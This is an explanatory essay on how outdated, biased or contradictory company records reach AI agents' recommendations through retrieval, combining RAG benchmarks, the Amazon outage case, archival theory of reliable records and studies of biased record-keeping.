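# How Flaws in an Organization's Records Reach AI Agents' Recommendations

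## From a stored document to an AI agent's recommendation

Organizations increasingly use AI agents to answer employees' questions and recommend what to do. An agent here is a language model that searches, reads and uses tools over several steps to answer a question or carry out a task. Much of what it reads is the organization's own records, which are documents that people made or received in their work and that the organization keeps as evidence of that work. These include chat messages and support tickets. Records go out of date, leave out one side of a matter or contradict each other, and an agent that relies on a flawed record can give flawed advice.

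Amazon described a case of this in March 2026, after its retail website had several outages within a week. In a public statement, it traced one of them to an engineer who followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki" (a set of web pages that staff write and edit). Amazon also called the cause "unrelated to AI" and blamed its own systems for letting one team's mistake spread further than it should have. It added that none of the outages involved AI-written code or Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud-computing business.

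AI has a larger role in the press reports. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that internal Amazon documents described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and named "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites the newspaper for four high-severity incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure during which shoppers could not check out. It also cites the newspaper for the detail that the briefing no longer mentioned generative AI by the time of the meeting, though *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) credits that detail to CNBC. Amazon denies the Financial Times's report that senior engineers would have to sign off on junior engineers' AI-assisted changes.

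The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests, because the briefing covered a pattern going back months and Amazon's statement covered only the recent outages. Amazon did not say which outage resulted from the wiki advice. Roytburg's headline links the advice to the crash of the retail site. However, when the site went down early that month, Amazon blamed "a software code deployment", as Rogelberg notes, and its later statement did not connect that crash to the advice.

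Amazon's statement also calls the cause "unrelated to AI". Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, a sardonic commentary on the statement, reads Amazon's own words as describing a chain of events in which the tool took in stale documentation, the engineer followed its bad advice, and too few safeguards stood between that one person and the live website. On this reading, Amazon named only the last link as the cause. A more charitable reading is that the engineer might have opened the same wiki page and made the same mistake without the tool. Amazon published neither the page nor the tool's answer, so outsiders cannot tell which reading is right. The incident is good evidence that an old document can lead to a real failure, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

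The disputed version now also appears in a public database of AI incidents. The entry, the OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), has an AI-generated summary that gives AI-assisted code as the cause and includes AWS among the affected services. An agent searching for the cause of the outages could find this entry as easily as Amazon's denial.

### How a document becomes advice

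In an invented example, a firm uses an AI agent for purchasing. Department managers can approve purchases on their own up to a limit, above which finance must also approve. The limit was $50,000 until finance lowered it to $25,000 and announced the change by email. Nobody updated the wiki page on purchasing, which still has the old figure. A manager asks the agent whether a $40,000 order of laboratory equipment needs finance's approval, which it does under the new limit.

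Before anyone asks the agent a question, software cuts each document in the corpus (all the documents the agent can search) into chunks, passages that it can index and retrieve separately. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026), which presents a collection of simulated company documents for testing search systems, mostly analyses chunks of 512 tokens, or less than a page. A token is a word or a piece of one. Cutting can separate a statement from whatever qualifies it. If the purchasing page opens with a note that finance is revising it, and the limit is three screens further down, the chunk with the limit won't include the note.

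Next comes the index. A keyword index records which words occur in which chunk, and the standard scoring formula for it, BM25, ranks a chunk higher the more often it contains the words of the query, with rare words counting for more. A vector index works on meaning instead. A separate model, the embedding model, turns each chunk into a long list of numbers (3,072 of them in the one that Sun and colleagues used), and its training makes texts of similar meaning come out as similar lists. At question time the same model converts the question, and the system compares the question's list *q* with each chunk's list *d* by their cosine similarity:

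cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

The value is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts are barely related. The system keeps the highest-scoring chunks, often ten.

Neither score depends on whether a text still applies. Two versions of the purchasing page that differ only in the dollar figure would score almost the same for the manager's question. Finance's email might score well below both if its subject line were "Housekeeping".

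Finally, the software places the retrieved chunks in the model's input next to the question, and the model writes an answer. This process is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Beyond Words* (2024), a paper on language models in risk analysis, describes the same sequence of embedding the documents, searching them with the user's question, and sending the results to the model along with that question. The model can also infer things the chunks don't state. From a rule that managers may approve up to $50,000 and an order of $40,000, it concludes that the manager can go ahead. No record at the firm contains that sentence, so someone who searched the wiki for the bad advice would not find it.

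Retrieved text is easier to correct than what the model learned in training. Training spreads knowledge through the model's numerical weights (researchers call this parametric knowledge), where nobody can look up or correct a fact as they would on a page. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis and Perez, 2020) introduced RAG by joining a trained model to a searchable index of Wikipedia. *Retro-li* (2024), a later paper on small retrieval systems, reports that this index held 100-word passages from a single December 2018 copy, and notes that an index is much easier to update than a model. The firm can therefore fix its problem by correcting one wiki page and indexing it again. Until the page is indexed again, the index will still hold the old text.

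The two kinds of knowledge are becoming less distinct. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) describes a way to train a model's memory component on text that the system retrieved earlier, so that it doesn't have to search for it again. If that text included an outdated wiki page, someone would have to correct the memory as well as the wiki.

An agent runs the whole cycle several times, using the results of each search to choose the next. *Onyx $10M Seed Funding Announcement* (Weaver, 2025) gives an example from a commercial product. A salesperson asks why the firm closed a deal with one customer so quickly. The agent decides it needs the history of that deal and information about how a normal deal goes, and searches sales records, call notes, email and chat for both. If it learns that the customer ran a trial, it looks up how that trial went and compares it with others. Then it checks its draft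 answer for contradictions and gaps, and searches again to resolve them.

An agent that searches repeatedly has more chances to find the record that corrects a stale one, but a stale record can also affect more of its later steps. Once the purchasing agent has read that $40,000 is under the limit, it has no reason to look for messages from finance, and it may compare suppliers and draft the order. It may also write itself a note about the limit and read the note next month. Sun and colleagues compared an agent that explored the files with search commands, for up to ten minutes per question, with a single keyword search. GPT-5.4 wrote the answers in both cases. The agent's answers were more complete, with 61.1% of the expected facts against 56.0%, and it retrieved 2.0 irrelevant documents per question against 9.0 for keyword search. But fewer of its answers were correct, 60.6% against 68.8%.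 Vector search had the lowest share of correct answers, at 51.4%.

### What a company's corpus contains

Companies do not publish their internal documents, so researchers who want to test such systems have to make some up. Other test collections for company use are often much tidier than a real company's files. WixQA, which *Corpus2Skill* (2026) uses for its main experiments, consists of 6,221 articles from one software company's help centre. For EnterpriseRAG-Bench, Sun and colleagues had language models write about 500,000 documents of a fictional AI company, in these proportions:

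| Source | Documents (approx.) |
|---|---|
| Slack (chat) | 275,000 |
| Gmail (email) | 120,000 |
| Linear (project tickets) | 35,000 |
| Google Drive (shared files) | 25,000 |
| HubSpot (sales records) | 15,000 |
| Fireflies (meeting transcripts) | 10,000 |
| GitHub (proposed code changes and reviews) | 8,000 |
| Jira (support tickets) | 6,000 |
| Confluence (wiki pages and procedures) | 5,000 |

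Chat and email make up almost 80% of the total, while the wiki, where people look up the rules, makes up 1%. Sun and colleagues chose these proportions to reflect real companies rather than measuring them at one. They then deliberately added disorder by moving documents into the wrong folders, scattering off-topic files, and writing near-copies of documents with particular facts changed.

They also measured how closely the documents resemble one another. For each of 1,000 sampled documents, they averaged the cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours. The result was 0.83 for both the simulated corpus and real documents from the company where most of them work, and 0.69 for a collection of web documents. Because the real documents scored the same, it is unlikely that the simulated corpus scored high only because language models tend to repeat themselves when given little guidance. (When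 Sun and colleagues asked one for 100 documents this way, over 40% were very similar to another in the set.) Between documents on different topics, the average similarity was 0.50 in the simulated corpus, 0.36 in the real one and 0.20 in the web collection, so the simulated corpus was more uniform in that respect.

That company is Onyx, which sells enterprise search and AI agents, including the product of Weaver, a co-author of the benchmark. Onyx has a commercial interest in the view that searching company documents is a distinct, hard problem. The comparison also uses only one real company, which is an AI software firm like the fictional one. The finding is still plausible, because people in a company write repeatedly about the same few projects, customers and rules, and often leave the earlier version in place when they revise something. The benchmark has no questions that ask for the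 latest document on a matter. Sun and colleagues leave such questions to future work, so the scores are of little use for judging how well a system tells an old rule from a new one.

When records closely resemble each other, an AI system can retrieve the wrong one, or retrieve the right one and still answer from another. Sugue (2026), in *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval*, reports an experiment by the AI vendor Seekr that tested these errors separately. Seekr put 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements to two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Given only the correct statement, the models answered 95.0% and 92.5% correctly. When Seekr added similar statements from other years alongside it, accuracy fell to 85.0% and 87.5%. When the models had to rely on a search through all the statements, accuracy fell to 37.1% and 30.4% of the questions they answered.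 Most of the loss came from retrieving the wrong year. The drop from adding similar statements was only eight questions for one model and four for the other, and both models date from 2024, so the exact rates deserve little weight.

### Propagation, and some arithmetic

A flaw in a record propagates if the agent would have made a different recommendation had the record been sound. Testing for this means replacing the flawed record with the sound version, keeping the question, the model and all other documents the same, and running the agent again. If the purchasing page had the correct $25,000 limit, the agent would tell the manager to get finance's approval for the $40,000 order, so the flaw propagates. For an order of $20,000 or $60,000, the advice is the same under either limit, so the flaw does not propagate, even though the agent relied on a stale page.

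The test requires comparing how often each recommendation appears over many runs, because models can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Deleting the flawed record is a different test from correcting it, because deletion may leave the agent with nothing to go on. Copies of the error can also hide its effect. If the old limit also appears in a training handout, correcting only the wiki page or only the handout might change nothing, even though the old limit is what misleads the agent. The test then requires correcting the figure everywhere it occurs.

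For a flaw to reach a decision, several things must happen in turn. The question has to touch a flawed record, the agent has to retrieve it and adopt what it finds there, and the reviewer, a person or a second model that checks the recommendation, has to miss the error. Suppose, with invented figures, that staff put 1,000 questions to an agent. Of these, 10% touch a stale document, which makes 100. The agent retrieves the stale document for 60% of them, or 60, and adopts its content in 40% of those, or 24. Reviewers catch 25% of the bad recommendations, or 6, and 18 get through:

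1,000 × 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.75 = 18

Because the rates at each stage multiply, halving any one of them halves the result. Nine bad recommendations remain if the firm cleans up half of its stale documents (assuming each draws the same number of questions), if the agent retrieves them half as often, or if it adopts them half as often. To get the same reduction from review, the share that reviewers miss would have to fall from 75% to 37.5%, so their catch rate would have to more than double, from 25% to 62.5%.

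All this assumes that a change at one stage doesn't affect the others, but it often does. Suppose that for 50 of the 100 questions, the stale document is the only one on its subject. The agent retrieves it 90% of the time and adopts it in 60% of those cases. For the other 50 questions, a newer document also exists, and the rates are 30% and 20%. The rates averaged over the two groups are still 60% and 40%, and multiplying them, as one might with averages from separate experiments, would still give 24 adoptions. The actual number is 27 + 3 = 30, because the documents the agent retrieves most often are also the ones it is most likely to adopt once retrieved.

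The same dependence weakens remedies. A filter could halve stale retrievals, from 60 to 30, by blocking all 15 in the group where a newer document exists and 15 of the 45 where none does. Adoptions would then fall from 30 to 18, not to 15, because the agent would have ignored many of the blocked documents anyway. Review can also depend on the earlier stages. A reviewer who checks the purchasing agent's advice against the wiki will find the $50,000 limit there and approve the order.

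The same arithmetic applies to stale, biased and contradictory records, though the rates may differ. A stale record was once right but no longer applies when the question is asked, like the wiki page with the old limit. Biased records are skewed by who wrote them and what they left out. If the firm's managers file complaints about suppliers but never praise, the suppliers it uses most will look the worst. Contradictory records support different answers to the same question, as the wiki page and finance's email do once the agent has retrieved both.

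## What archivists mean by a trustworthy record

The wiki page that misled the purchasing agent was the wrong one to act on, even though it was genuine, nobody had tampered with it, and its figure was right when someone typed it. Archivists look after records for people who did not witness the events, and they have separate terms for the ways a record can deserve trust or fail to.

### Reliability, authenticity and accuracy

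*Reliability and Authenticity* (Duranti, 1995) defines a record as reliable when people can treat it as the fact it is evidence of. A reliable certificate of citizenship, for example, can stand in for the fact that someone is a citizen. Reliability comes from how people made the record. Its form has to be complete, which usually means it has at least a date and a signature. Its makers also have to follow a procedure, with rules on, for example, who may sign and where to file the record. A stricter procedure makes the record more reliable.

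A record is authentic if it is what it appears to be, because nobody altered or replaced it while sending or storing it. Proving that a record is authentic does not make it more reliable, so a carelessly written message is just as unreliable after someone puts an electronic seal on it. Duranti thought that offices in the 1990s were making the mistake of buying seals and time stamps while their staff practised "the sloppiest records creation ever".

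A record is accurate if its content is right. The 1995 article has no separate test for accuracy. Its closest term is "genuineness", which readers may presume when a record is both reliable and authentic. InterPARES, an international research project on electronic records that began in 1999, later treated accuracy as a separate quality. Under its 2008 framework, which InterPARES Trust (a later phase of the project) quotes, whoever makes a record is solely responsible for its reliability. If that is right, a company cannot make its records more reliable by buying better search software.

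*Concepts, Principles, and Methods for the Management of Electronic Records* (Duranti, 2001) describes a Canadian case in which the procedure was missing. In 1996, a commission of inquiry into the deployment of Canadian forces to Somalia asked for the message logs of the national defence operations centre. Some entries were empty, and some serial numbers were missing or appeared twice. Investigators found no evidence of tampering but could not rule it out, because the centre had no standard procedure for the log, no audits and no effective security, and its staff tended to bypass the awkward system. The commission concluded that the logs were not a reliable record, and nobody could tell which entries were accurate, though many may have been.

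The qualities also come apart in less dramatic cases. These invented records all concern the purchasing firm's approval limit, which finance lowered from $50,000 to $25,000:

| Record | Reliable? | Authentic? | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed memo from finance, filed by the records office, that mistypes the new limit as $52,000 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unsigned, undated copy of the new rule with the right figure | No | Unknown | Yes |
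| Certified copy of the old $50,000 policy | Yes | Yes | Yes for the past, no for today |

Reliability is a good reason to believe a record, but it doesn't guarantee that the record is correct. Finance mistyped the limit when it wrote the memo. Duranti compares a memo that a manager signs and sends through the records office with one that the manager emails straight to an employee. A reader may act on the signed memo but should verify the email. By that standard, an agent told to prefer reliable records would follow the mistyped memo over the email in which finance announced the correct limit.

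The unsigned copy has the opposite problem, because its figure is right but an agent has no way to tell it from a copy with a wrong figure. If the agent ignored all unsigned copies, it would miss the right answer. A copy isn't necessarily less reliable than its original. Officials in Roman towns transcribed private agreements into public registers, and those copies were more reliable than the originals because the officials followed a public procedure.

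The certified copy is the hardest of these cases for an AI agent. It has the same force as the original policy and remains excellent evidence that finance once set the limit at $50,000. Reliability and authenticity do not cover whether a rule still applies, and they did not need to, because people mostly consult archives to learn what happened. But the manager wants to know what to do today, so an agent could rely on a record that passes every archival test and still give outdated advice.

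### A record among its neighbours

Archivists also want to know a record's provenance, which covers who created it, in what activity, and which other records it belongs with. The principle of provenance developed in French and Dutch archives in the nineteenth century and has two working rules. Archivists keep the records of different creators separate, a rule called *respect des fonds*. They also keep each creator's files and folders as the creator arranged them, which is called original order.

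A library instead shelves books by subject, whoever wrote them, and a search index in effect does the same. A vector index places finance's policy, a sales team's notes for new hires and a complaint about slow approvals close together because all three are about purchasing. This makes documents easier to find, but it hides the fact that only the policy comes from the department that sets the limit.

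Archivists care about neighbouring records because many records make little sense without them. Someone who reads an email that says "Yes, go ahead" needs the previous message to know what was approved. Duranti calls this link between a record and the ones before and after it the archival bond, and counts it among the seven necessary components of a record. The others are the medium, the content, the form, the action that gave rise to the record, the persons involved, and the wider context of law, administration and procedure. Neighbouring records can also reveal faults, such as the missing serial numbers in the Canadian logs, which were visible only to someone who read the entries as a series.

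Some archivists extend provenance to include the society around a record's creator. Tom Nesmith gives the example of a fur trader's journal from 1802–1803, written on birchbark. The trader's name and employer do not explain the use of birchbark, which came from the writing practices of Aboriginal communities, so Nesmith includes the relations between those communities and Europeans in the journal's provenance.

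In computing, "provenance" can also mean the chain of steps and inputs that produced a particular output, which is more clearly called lineage. The lineage of the purchasing agent's advice would include the version of the wiki page in the index, the chunk that the search returned and the model that wrote the answer. A reviewer could use it to trace the advice back to the wiki page, but would need the page's archival provenance to learn that its author worked in sales and never consulted finance. Even a reviewer who knew all about the author would need the lineage to find out whether the agent had read the page.

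Research on AI training data has mostly adopted the computing sense of provenance. The Data Provenance Initiative, for instance, traces training datasets largely to establish their sources, licences and rights holders. An archivist would find this too narrow, since a dataset can have many makers, including the people who labelled it and those who decided what to leave out. A dataset also still needs interpreting after someone has filled in a standard form about it.

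Frances Corry, of the University of Pittsburgh, argues that archives can learn from AI research. The university's summary of the argument, *New Open-Access Article* (Pejathaya, 2026), notes that archival theory already shaped the "datasheets" in which AI researchers describe their datasets. Corry asks whether similar documents could in turn help archives tell users the story behind a collection. A company could also write them for its shared folders. Half a page on who wrote a set of purchasing notes, for whom and in what year would help an agent as much as it would help a new employee.

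### What chunking removes

A record's meaning depends on the context in which people created it, and chunked retrieval removes much of that context, so an AI agent may misread a record that has nothing wrong with it. Suppose finance keeps a correct page listing each office's approval limits. The heading "Singapore office" is at the end of one chunk, and its table of limits is at the start of the next. An agent that retrieves only the table may give a manager in Boston the Singapore limit.

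A sentence that names the rule, the office, the date and the department can stand alone, so Duranti's statement that information is "meaningless out of context" is too strong as a general claim. How much context matters also varies with the kind of text, as Hou and Chen (2026) show in *ConTra*. They trained a small language model to read a long document and write a short note for each chunk, such as the company and year that a financial table refers to. The system stored each note in front of its chunk, where both the search and a second model that reorders the results could use it. The score for search quality runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant chunks appear nearer the top of the results. The notes raised it from 0.166 to 1.000 for insurance tables whose country appeared only in a distant heading, but only from 0.846 to 0.851 for stories and screenplays.

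Search works worst on company records that follow a template, because the details that distinguish one document from another may appear only once. In *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025) searched 362 non-disclosure agreements split into chunks of 500 characters. More than 95% of the chunks returned came from the wrong agreement. Those chunks could be authentic, reliable and accurate, and still concern another company's contract.

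Both studies measured whether a system finds the right passage, not whether a model misunderstands that passage once it has it. So they show that lost context leads agents to the wrong record, but they support the claim about misreading only indirectly. The distinction makes little difference to the manager in Boston, but it matters a great deal to the firm, because better search would not prevent a misreading.

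#### Notes and metadata

Reuter and colleagues restored the missing context by having a model summarize each agreement in about 150 characters and placing that summary in front of each of the agreement's chunks. The search then returned fewer chunks from the wrong documents in all four of their legal collections. Summaries written from a general instruction worked better than those written from a detailed instruction that legal experts had helped design.

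Some generated notes are false, though. Hou and Chen checked the notes for 200 chunks by hand and found factual errors in 4.5%. At that rate, a corpus of 700,000 chunks would have more than 30,000 false notes. The error rate rose to 16% when they trained the model without a penalty for unsupported statements. Search scores are a poor guide to these errors, because a note that wrongly names the executive in the question can raise a chunk's ranking even if the chunk describes someone else. The agent then receives a sound record with a false note attached.

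Such notes also relate a chunk only to its own document. *Cross-Document Topic-Aligned Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) objects that, with the version the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, the search still returns disconnected fragments, only with better labels, when several people have written about a topic independently. For the purchasing firm, a note could state that a chunk comes from the wiki page on approvals, but it could not record the archival bond between that page and the email in which finance changed the rule, because the model that wrote the note was not given the email.

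Structured metadata, such as dates and sources in labelled fields, avoids the risk of invented prose if the values come from the system that holds the record. But models do not use every field equally well. In *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and Mitrović (2026) turned passages into short single-fact records and added one type of metadata at a time, without telling the models how to use it. They scored answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the correct ones. On questions about who held a position in a given year, adding the dates between which each fact was true raised the score by 0.22. Then adding the source's web address, the extraction date and the number of verifications lowered it by 0.01.

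That second group of fields is the nearest thing in the experiment to provenance, though an archivist would hardly count a web address as provenance. It did improve results by 0.05 on questions that require combining several facts, but about 40% of that gain came from removing a distracting identifier field. The models were from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make more use of a source's name.

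In one result that bears directly on chunking, splitting the text into separate facts lowered the score by 0.035 on questions about longer passages where several dated events run together. Adding dates lowered it by another 0.01. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute this to the loss of the narrative that connected the facts.

Archivists should accept metadata in principle, since they recommend it themselves. Duranti recommends a profile for every record and a classification code that makes the archival bond explicit. But she warns that parts of an electronic record may not exist unless someone deliberately creates them. Nobody at the purchasing firm entered an end date for the $50,000 limit, so no software can attach one to the chunk.

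#### Opening the whole file

An agent can go beyond retrieved chunks by opening the file, looking through its folder and reading the documents next to it, much as a researcher does in an archive. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works as a corpus grows. The study used the simulated company documents of EnterpriseRAG-Bench and added more and more other files while keeping the 500 questions and the relevant documents the same. It compared an agent that listed folders, searched for words and opened files, with up to 80 model calls per question, to a single keyword search that passed five chunks to the same model.

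With 1,144 documents, the agent and keyword search scored about the same, 77.4 and 74.7 out of 100. With all 511,959 documents, the agent fell to 30.7 and keyword search to 50.5. The agent had trouble finding files. In a test with 150 of the questions on the full corpus, it found at least one relevant document for 39% of them, against 72% for keyword search. The agent scored 85.9 on the questions where it found a relevant document, and keyword search scored 73.8 on the questions where it found one. These are different sets of questions, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the archivists' view that reading more of the file helps.

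Combining the two worked best. An agent that began with a ranked keyword search, and could then search again or open the files it found, scored 69.4 on the full corpus, against 54.8 for keyword search alone and 36.9 for the agent that browsed folders. This is the strongest reply to the argument about chunking, because such an agent can recover the heading above the table. But it still has to notice that a heading is missing, and opening a file may not show all of it. In this experiment, the browsing agent's tool returned only the first 8,000 characters of a document.

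Browsing also depends on how people have arranged and named their files. In tests reported in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026), agents needed 3 to 6 rounds of searching when all files were in one folder under descriptive names, and 7 to 16 when the same files had random names and were in folders nested ten deep. The Archives and Records Association's *AI preparedness guidelines for archivists* warn against tidying up the original files before an agent uses them, because file names, dates and folder structures are part of the record. A separate index with clearer names would help the agent and leave the original order unchanged.

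A weaker form of the argument therefore holds. Chunking removes context, but adding notes and metadata or supplying whole files restores much of what was inside the document. These methods restore less of the context that comes from relations between documents, and none that nobody wrote down. An agent is most likely to misread a sound record when it has no sign that context is missing.

### Whether records can be impartial

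The argument so far depends on a record being good evidence when read in its full context, but archivists disagree about whether it is. Hilary Jenkinson, a British archivist, gave the classic defence of records as evidence in *A Manual of Archive Administration* (1922). He argued that people make records to get their work done, not to inform posterity, so they have no reason to mislead later readers about questions they never considered. The archivist's duty, in his view, is to keep the records intact. His argument doesn't require clerks to be honest or fair-minded. A manager's angry complaint about a supplier may be unfair, but it is impartial evidence that the manager complained.

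Duranti relies more on rules than on the innocence of the people who make records. People can use a record to establish facts they did not witness if a competent person made it soon after the event, in the regular course of work, with a duty to get it right or a direct interest in doing so. On this view, good procedure reduces the risk of bias, and the answer to bad records is stricter record-making.

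In *Trusting Records in a Postmodern World* (2001), MacNeil traces those rules to the seventeenth century, when John Locke and others came to treat most knowledge as a matter of probable evidence and assumed that unbiased people who saw the same evidence would reach the same conclusion. She calls reliability and authenticity "historical constructs, not eternal verities". A signature is supposed to guarantee that a record is true, but it can also stop people from asking whether it is. Audit trails and access controls protect records and also let an organization watch its staff.

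Other critics focus on which records survive. Verne Harris, who worked with the archives of apartheid South Africa, described what reaches researchers as "a sliver of a sliver of a sliver", because officials destroy some records and archivists choose among the rest. Terry Cook, a Canadian archivist, argued that archivists have never been neutral guardians, because their choices help shape a society's memory. He wanted them to admit this and share those choices with the communities concerned.

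The two sides agree more on practice than on theory. MacNeil rejects the idea that documents give no access to reality, and she still wants standards for records so that the public can hold officials to account. She objects to treating those standards as beyond question. That is a real danger with AI agents, because their fluent answers can make the records behind them look more complete than they are. Finn and Khosrowi (2026), in *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of 'instant history'*, discuss an assistant for the European Parliament's archives that answers from at most ten documents, chosen from 75,000 checked files out of 1.5 million available. One admirer wrote online that history was now available in a way that "is not intermediated, is not filtered, not opinionated".

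The critics' most useful point for a company is that a set of records can mislead even when each record is sound. If the purchasing firm's managers file only complaints about suppliers, each complaint can pass Duranti's test, but an agent that counts them may still recommend dropping the best supplier.

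## Bias and gaps in what gets recorded

The complaints about suppliers mislead the agent because the managers never filed any praise. Suppose, similarly, that a delivery company has two depots of the same size, and each had 20 safety incidents last quarter. Staff at the first depot reported 90% of theirs and staff at the second reported 30%, so the company has 18 reports from the first and 6 from the second. A manager asks an AI agent which depot is more dangerous. The agent reads all 24 reports and answers that the first is three times as dangerous. In fact the two are equally dangerous, but staff at the first reported more of their incidents.

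All 24 reports are true, but the set as a whole is biased because 16 other reports were never written. Checking each document against the facts would reveal a false statement, but not this kind of bias. A reviewer could compare every report with security footage, find nothing wrong and approve the ranking. To test whether the bias affected the ranking, the company would have to add the 16 missing reports, rather than correct an existing one, and ask the agent again. The agent would then count 20 incidents at each depot.

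Records become skewed in at least three ways. People leave some things unrecorded, write others down to justify what they did, and measure one quantity when they want to know another.

### What people never write down

A file can be thin for reasons other than carelessness, as the sociologist Harold Garfinkel argued in an essay with Egon Bittner, "'Good' Organizational Reasons for 'Bad' Clinic Records". Trace (2002), in *What is Recorded is Never Simply ‘What Happened’*, a review of research on record-making, summarizes their argument that clinic records look incomplete and unclear to an outsider but make sense to someone who knows the routines that staff created them to serve. A note for a colleague who already knows the patient can leave out most of what a stranger, or an AI agent, would need.

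Ngin (1994), in *Recordkeeping Practices of Nurses in Hospitals*, observed nurses in three US hospitals and found that they kept two kinds of notes. Most of their writing went into the official medical record, as assessments, care plans and progress notes, which they told Ngin they wrote mainly to satisfy regulators and the law. To do their work, they relied on a personal worksheet and the Kardex, a folder of index cards that they called "the bible". They recorded details such as a patient being hard of hearing or tending to pull at an intravenous line on the Kardex, if anywhere. Nurses wrote on the cards in pencil and erased lapsed orders, and hospitals rarely filed the cards. Nurses threw away their worksheets at the end of the shift, after copying what they thought relevant into the official notes.

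An agent with access to the whole medical record would therefore have missed the documents that the nurses trusted most. These hospitals kept most nursing notes on paper, and electronic systems may since have captured some of what the cards held. But a fuller electronic record can convey less. Rawls (2008), in *Harold Garfinkel, Ethnomethodology and Workplace Studies*, recounts a study by Christian Heath and Paul Luff of British doctors who refused to use a new computer system. Their old notes gave the complaint, the diagnosis and the treatment in two or three lines. A doctor who doubted a complaint put it in quotation marks, or wrote a trivial treatment under a serious complaint, and colleagues recognized the doubt. The doctors could make little of the new system's records, which were more complete but lacked these signals.

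People outside the organization also affect what gets recorded. In *When data drive health*, Koopman, Jones and colleagues (2021) argue that the data that clinics keep often depend on what health insurers need to know. If the delivery company's insurer asked only about injuries, the incident form might have no space for near misses, and an agent would find no sign that any had happened.

Albert Meehan's research on the policing of juveniles is the closest real parallel to the depots in Trace's review. In one suburban US town, residents pressed the police not to arrest their children, so officers began watching the teenagers instead. They noted what they saw on small cards that had no room for a full account and stayed inside the department. Meehan reported that towns with apparently equal levels of juvenile misbehaviour had very different official crime rates. Ranking the towns by those rates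 would repeat the agent's mistake.

Missing records distort a comparison most when they follow a pattern. If both depots had reported 30% of their incidents, the agent would have found six reports from each and ranked them correctly, though it would have badly underestimated the total. Police records follow a pattern. Merry Morash, whom Trace also reviews, found that boys who broke the law with friends were among the most likely to have an arrest record, and girls in all-girl groups the least likely. Officers had learned to look for certain signs, so the records partly reflect whom they were watching.

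Verne Harris's idea of the "archival sliver" also applies to this stage, because Harris argued that even an archive with every record a country had produced would give only a narrow view of life there. Similarly, giving an agent access to every folder in a company doesn't give it information that nobody wrote down.

### What people write to justify themselves

People write some records because they expect someone to question what they did. John Van Maanen and Brian Pentland, who studied police officers and auditors, distinguished a record's technical uses, such as jogging the memory, from its rhetorical use, which is to show outsiders that the work was done properly. They concluded that the rhetorical use generally mattered more to the people inside. Trace quotes an incident from Van Maanen's fieldwork in which an officer handed his sergeant the reports on an arrest, and the sergeant told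 him he had better claim that the kick to his face came before the patrol wagon, or he would face a brutality complaint. After two rewrites, the sergeant was satisfied that the report protected them both.

If the kick came later, that report was wrong, and a witness could expose the error. But people can often justify themselves in a record without stating anything false. Meehan found that officers wrote arrest reports to make their actions look proper to a court, sometimes by inventing facts but also by selecting and reframing them. Research on parole officers found that they might start a record to threaten a parolee, to get rid of a troublesome one or to protect themselves from a supervisor. The recorded violation may be real, but another parolee who did the same thing may have no entry.

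Edwin Lemert found that the recommendations in juvenile court files often had no clear connection with the facts recorded there. Community pressure had influenced some outcomes, and probation officers could write the report to fit. This counts against Jenkinson's view that people make records only to get their work done. It also matters for agents that use past decisions as precedents, because an agent that searched those files for the court's reasons could find reasons written to suit a decision already made.

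The style of a record is a poor guide to whether it reports speech word for word. Malcolm Coulthard compared police interview records and found that some written from memory looked more like a linguist's word-for-word transcript than the supposedly verbatim records made at the time. The officers writing from memory were composing the speech, and they paid more attention to making it look real.

Trace chose to review police, court and parole records, whose writers expect hostile readers, so the tendency to shape records is probably stronger there than in ordinary meeting notes. An incident report at a depot is more like a police record, since insurers, regulators and lawyers may all read it. The studies are decades old, and they describe how people shape records but don't measure how often they do it. In one of them, Nancy Cochran and colleagues argued that people can bend a record to their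 purposes when its categories are vague and they can choose what to enter. A box marked "driver error" leaves much more room for this than a device that logs a truck's speed every second.

### Measures that stand in for something else

Records can also be complete and accurate and still measure the wrong thing. A clear example is a predictive algorithm that predates today's AI agents. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied software that US health systems used to choose patients for a programme that gave people with complex health needs dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The algorithm predicted patients' medical costs, which insurance claims record precisely, rather than their health, which no single number measures.

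Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the algorithm's inputs and scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital, along with data on their later health. The algorithm did not use race as an input. Black and White patients with the same score had similar costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 the following year and White patients $4,995, so anyone who checked the predictions against the bills would have found little wrong.

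Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias when they compared the scores with how ill patients were. At the 97th percentile, above which the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Closing that gap would have raised the Black share of the patients put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%. The gap arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. To explain the lower spending, the researchers point to obstacles such as transport and time off work, and to distrust and discrimination in the health system. When a group gets less care than it needs, an accurate prediction of its costs underestimates its needs.

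Changing what the algorithm predicted helped, whereas more data of the same kind would not have. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new algorithms on the hospital's own data, changing only the measure they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the algorithm predicted total costs and 26.7% when it predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions. The second algorithm was modestly worse at predicting costs, since the patients it selected accounted for 12.1% of all spending instead of 16.5%.

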